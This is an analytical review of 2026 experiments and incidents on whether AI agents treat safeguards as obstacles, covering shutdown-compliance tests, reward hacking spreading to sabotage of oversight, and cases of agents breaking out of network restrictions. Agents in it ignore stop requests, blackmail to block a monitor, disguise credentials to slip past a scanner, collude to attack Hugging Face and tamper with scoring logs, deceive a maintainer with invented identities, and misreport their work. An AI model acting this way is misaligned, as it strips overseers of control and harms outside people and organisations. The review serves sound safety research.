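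Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 0.4%, although its predecessor, Grok 4, had often failed to comply in Palisade's test.

But the two tests measure different things. Palisade's models could tamper with the shutdown script, while the models in *ShutdownMod* could only stop, refuse, postpone, check the signature or keep working. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would count as fully compliant. The low rates therefore don't show that newer models have lost the tendency Palisade found.

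The results also changed a lot when the models couldn't check who had sent a request. In a separate test without the signature, the researchers also hid requests to stop in files and data that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore these, since anyone could have written them.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature available | Ignored a real request, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
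|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures are for Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of real requests to stop when it couldn't check them and none when it could, which suggests it was guarding against impostors rather than protecting its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a real request but also stopped for most of the hidden ones. Although a stranger could stop Gemini with a line in a spreadsheet, a test that counts only refusals would rank it as the safer of the two.

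Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Another AI model classified the agents' stated reasons and attributed between 12% and 26% of failures, depending on the dataset, to putting the task first. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A more innocent failure was agreeing to stop but selecting the option for postponing, which accounted for 18.5% of failures on SWE-chat.

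The wording of the request also mattered. When the signature was available, agents complied most often if the message said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This fits the argument about obstacles, because stopping loses nothing when finishing the task would no longer achieve anything. But without the signature, agents complied most often with an emergency halt from a human overseer, so the value of the remaining work can't be the only influence.

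Evidence on timing is mixed. An agent has the most to lose from a stop when it has nearly finished but hasn't yet submitted its work. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in a session to 6.1% near the end. But Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

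A model that recites a rule correctly may still break it when it can act. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* with two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models worked for a simulated bank that forbade making any transfer above $1,000 or splitting a large transfer into smaller ones. In one condition they could only reply in writing. In the other two they had a tool for making transfers, and the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers in one and let them through in the other. The experiment had 1,500 runs in all. The table shows how often a model with the tool made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

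| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer relabelled as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama never advised breaking the rule when it could only write. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in writing, but in the paper's results Mistral gave advice that broke the rule in up to 18% of cases. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% both with and without the transfer tool. The comparison is also inherently limited, since a model without the tool can't make a forbidden transfer.

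Having tools evidently mattered a lot for Llama, but the pattern doesn't look like planning. An emergency makes the transfer more valuable, so a planner should be more willing to break the rule, yet Llama broke it least often then. Both models broke it most often when the request called the transfer an adjustment. They may not have recognised that the limit still applied, and any penalty or filter that has to identify a detour first has the same weakness. The user had also asked for the forbidden transfer, so a model could make it without any planning, simply by obeying the user over the bank.

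Splitting a payment is closer to a real workaround. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. The model refused and cited the limit when it didn't have the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool and there was nothing to block it.

Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should count attempts as well as completed violations, because blocking an action hides the agent's willingness to take it. This is good advice, but their main figures for it are puzzling. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs when the software allowed them. Blocking can't explain the lower figure, because the software didn't block any transfers in those runs.

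### Does cheating on tests spread to sabotage of oversight?

If Soares's argument from long tasks is right, a habit learned on one kind of obstacle will carry over to others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a relevant experiment in November 2025, which Jose and Stastny describe in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). MacDiarmid's team trained models on programming tasks with flawed tests, so that a model could earn its reward by exploiting the flaws instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Models that learned to do this also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to share their developers' aims and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained them to do so.

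Arun Jose and Julian Stastny, who work with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, independently reproduced the central result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so only cheating could earn the reward. They then measured misbehaviour in other settings. In one, the model finds out that its company is about to switch on a monitor that can detect misaligned thinking, and it has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. Misbehaviour rose in the training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others.

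A change in the instructions during training prevented the spread. When the prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny say that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, while Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

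If the effect of the prompt is real, it is evidence against one version of Soares's argument. Both groups of models learned to get past the tests. If that skill, or the habit of using it, were enough to make a model get round a monitor, both groups should have become worse, but only the group that wasn't told the cheating was acceptable did. This suggests that the harm came from how the model interpreted the cheating. A model that learns to do something it associates with bad behaviour may become more inclined to behave badly in general.

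The experiment doesn't settle the matter, though. It trained the model for only 24 steps, while companies train agents at length to persist through long tasks. A test of a program is also a check on the model's work, so the habit may have spread from one safeguard to another. That leaves open whether it would also spread to safeguards from ordinary obstacles such as broken servers, which matters more for the obstacle claim.

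Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before teaching it to cheat. They first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed convinced: it spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Developers who relied on its stated views would have expected the opposite. Similarly, a planner's exemption for its safeguards could look secure in conversation and still not survive later training.

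### Do agents behave differently because they are being tested?

Rates of bad behaviour vary widely between experiments. In a 2025 Anthropic study summarised in *The Law of Stop*, leading models managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace them. They blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. *Instrumental Choices* found that models took shortcuts in 5.1% of runs. The experiments differed in the models they used, the opportunities they offered and the pressure they applied. In the blackmail scenario, the model faced a threat, knew a secret and had hardly any ordinary work to do.

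*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect itself or another model, in some cases by disabling a shutdown process. This goes beyond the claim that a planner treats safeguards as obstacles to its goal, because nobody had given the models the goal of protecting each other. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such tests often describe the situation in ways that put special pressure on the model.

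In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues tested in more realistic settings whether agents would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that no one had assigned. They gave the agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals from change. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, rates of scheming were low under realistic conditions but depended heavily on short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. A developer might add such a line just to make an agent more useful. The two studies count different things, so their rates can't be compared.

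Recognising a test could make a model more or less likely to bypass a safeguard. A model that takes a shutdown warning to be part of a puzzle may disable the script as the solution, while one that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test," and complied with the maintenance freeze. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear remarks of this sort in 1,680 runs, and the agent didn't take the shortcut in 10 of the runs that contained them. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and some of the models' reasoning was encrypted, so they may have recognised the test much more often.

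*ShutdownMod* asked two other AI models how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average score was 0.975 for its Terminal-Bench transcripts, 0.948 for its SWE-bench transcripts, and 0.788 for those based on real developers' sessions. A set of transcripts from real use scored 0.807. Models failed to comply with 1.4% of requests in the sessions based on real developers' work, a rate between those for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. If awareness of testing had a strong effect in one direction, this rate should have been higher or lower than both. But the sessions also differed in their tasks and software, which could have hidden such an effect.

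### A safeguard and a broken tool

If the obstacle claim is true, an agent will get round a safeguard as readily as a fault that is equally hard to bypass. None of these experiments tests whether the agent behaves differently when an ordinary obstacle replaces the safeguard.

*Instrumental Choices* comes closest to testing this by comparing versions of its tasks that forbid or permit the same shortcut. Forbidding the shortcut reduced its use from 17 runs in 210 to 4. Nobody was observing the agent in either version, so a planner that gave the rule no weight would have used the shortcut equally often in both. The rule evidently influenced the agents, at least when the official route was open and they had little need of the shortcut.

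The experiment lacks a version in which the official route is blocked but the shortcut is permitted. Without it, it is hard to tell how much the prohibition reduced use of the shortcut, which agents took in 37 of the 210 blocked runs. If agents with permission would take the shortcut in 200 of 210 runs, the prohibition would be preventing more than four-fifths of those detours. But if they would take it in only 40, perhaps because they seldom find it, the prohibition would be preventing almost none.

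A direct test could use two versions of the budget task. In one, the finance department has refused the transfer. In the other, it has approved the transfer, but the usual tool is broken. In both, a second tool would complete the transfer with the same number of steps and the same chance of success. An agent that used the second tool equally often in both versions would be treating the refusal as an ordinary fault. If it used the tool less often after a refusal, researchers could lower the chance of detection to see whether an exemption or deterrence was responsible.

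## Have AI agents got round real safeguards without being asked to?

Several AI agents got round real safeguards without being asked to in 2026, on real networks and sometimes harming organisations that had nothing to do with their task. Like the experiments, these incidents don't show whether the agents would have treated a broken tool the same way. But developers and outside investigators have described what the agents did and, in some cases, what they wrote as they reasoned. The useful questions about each case are which safeguard the agent crossed, whether the task required crossing it, what purpose the agent recorded, and what the investigators concluded. The obstacle claim predicts a workaround only where the safeguard blocked the agent's best plan.

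### A result posted in the wrong place

In July 2026, OpenAI described a persistent model it had developed for long tasks. The model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the outside network, then submitted its result publicly.

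The model's instructions differ on whether the task required the submission. OpenAI doesn't quote the model's reasoning here, but it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. If the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack, it would have thought the public submission was part of its job. That would excuse its choice of where to post, but it would still have treated the network restriction like an equipment fault. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

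The model's purpose is clearer in another case. It found that other systems had solved its problem but that their solutions were private, so it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, and the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The model could still have tried to solve the problem itself, but a safeguard that blocks only a shortcut is still an obstacle to a planner. Because the model was open with the user about what it was doing, it probably had no hidden agenda.

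OpenAI paused access, retrained the model and added monitoring. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. That same day, it worked out that other OpenAI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents were taking a test without the new safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way, which the test's developers didn't intend. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections to measure what the models could do.

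The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of these joined the attack. Together, the agents got past the barriers separating them from each other and from the internet, and then Hugging Face's access controls.

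Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they could pass only by cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI never ran such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on stealing answers, as Fortune (2026) had in July. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

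According to METR, the agents treated monitoring itself as an obstacle. The check they expected deterred them from handing in the flag, much as a high chance of a halt deters the agent with the old password. But instead of accepting an honest failure, they tried to defeat the check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful alterations, all of them small tests. Wherever METR found a stated reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat better evidence of their aims.

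One agent's notes resemble the comparison of plans in the approval example. The agent had prepared an experiment that involved tampering with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases, with perhaps more than a 20% risk of spoiling its own result, and it removed the experiment before submitting.

Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a planner that scored only its own task would not do. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to many of them and because they were inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part, though at least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings,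 and newcomers may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. The obstacle claim therefore better explains why agents began looking for a way to cheat than why hundreds of them joined in.

The behaviour had started two months earlier, during ordinary work. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete from linked files, but the agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to bypass the network restriction and failed. This is one of the clearest examples of what Soares described, because only the restriction kept the agent from doing its task, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. By 26 May, other agents had managed to reach the internet.

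OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents built a new one by another route two days later. OpenAI says these agents had trained while a message board and internet access were available. If runs that used these earned more reward, training would have strengthened the habit, as it did with the old password. In that case, the agents in July may have been repeating something that had worked before, with less foresight than the attack suggests. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

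### Deceiving a reviewer when the task was solvable

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI gives the number of runs and actions for two models, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

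| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

No agent broke out of its test environment, since AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, where a human maintainer had to approve changes. The agent invented several identities to press the maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent had tried to deceive the person who could grant permission, as the sales-report agent does when it leaves an awkward detail out of its request.

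AISI had misconfigured some agents' prompts, which gave those agents reason to think they couldn't succeed within the rules. Others had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went beyond its scope. AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task and that deception was a by-product of their persistence.

That conclusion is convincing for the runs in which the task looked impossible. In the others, the agents could succeed within the limits of the test, so the obstacle claim doesn't by itself predict that they would try to get around those limits. A planner might still have done so if the intended route looked less certain, but sending malicious code to strangers and waiting for them to accept it is a poor choice for an agent with working instructions. It seems more likely that the agents had a habit of trying everything or mistakenly believed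 that the people were part of the exercise, though AISI reports mixed evidence on what they believed. AISI also hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for certain purposes, so they broke a limit that nobody had stated.

AISI later ran simulated tests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given fewer tests. In some tests Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of scope, so missing instructions can't fully explain its behaviour. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and proceeded anyway, because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Carlsmith's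 critics expect a planner with a list of prohibitions to use the second of these justifications. But OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI notes that Astra may have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the decisions people made. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That fairly describes ExploitGym and the AISI challenge, but not the spreadsheet or the training contest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, points out that several developers have the same problem despite enormous commercial incentives to fix it, which suggests to him that the behaviour is hard to train away. That would support the view that exemptions are fragile. The five models that stayed within AISI's limits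 are weak evidence against it, since some may have been unable to do what Mythos 5 did.

### More persistence, less respect for scope

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

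This is close to what Soares's argument from long tasks predicts, and it comes from a developer with good reason to want both qualities. But the reports give no rates, and a single model that improved in one respect and got worse in another doesn't show that the first change caused the second. OpenAI also says retraining kept its July model aligned over longer runs, so developers may be able to reduce the conflict.

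On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) summarises three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Agents used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. The payment requirement was plainly an obstacle to getting the data, but the false tip is harder to explain as a way round an obstacle.

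Later that month, the research company Trajectory Labs asked roughly 40 agents for the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account, says that the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the problem set, and posed as Epoch AI staff. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to break in, but they couldn't honestly report failure without disobeying the order never to give up. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took far fewer shortcuts when they could finish by reporting that they were blocked. The case is therefore better evidence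 of what such agents can do than of what they do under normal instructions.

### METR's collection and the missing cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had gathered 44 cases by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In each, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades the cases on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to conceal this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model ranks the cases within each tier by how difficult the same overreach would have been for a person to carry out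 and how hard the deception would be to discover.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent did something that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The agents in July came closer to doing this, though the steps they took to set up their alterations remained visible in the transcripts.

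The collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many settings, but it can't show how common it is. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of successful cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published assessments of its models, so a company that reports more will look worse. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company didn't discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

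Most public reports also give too little detail to establish why an agent acted as it did. The security company Manifold lists 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them and the exact model in 12%, with a median delay of 70 days. METR's inquiry was much more detailed, but OpenAI set its dates and could remove non-public information. The investigators also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

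Reports seldom include runs in which nothing happened. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, is an exception, and it applies to hacking tasks with the developers' filters switched off. For the attack on Hugging Face, the number of agents OpenAI launched is known only as "tens of thousands". The 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1.4% of 50,000. They did not decide independently, since they shared a message board and nearly all ran on the same model. Some of AISI's agents likewise reused accounts left by an earlier agent. Each incident is therefore closer to a single observation than its count of agents or actions suggests.
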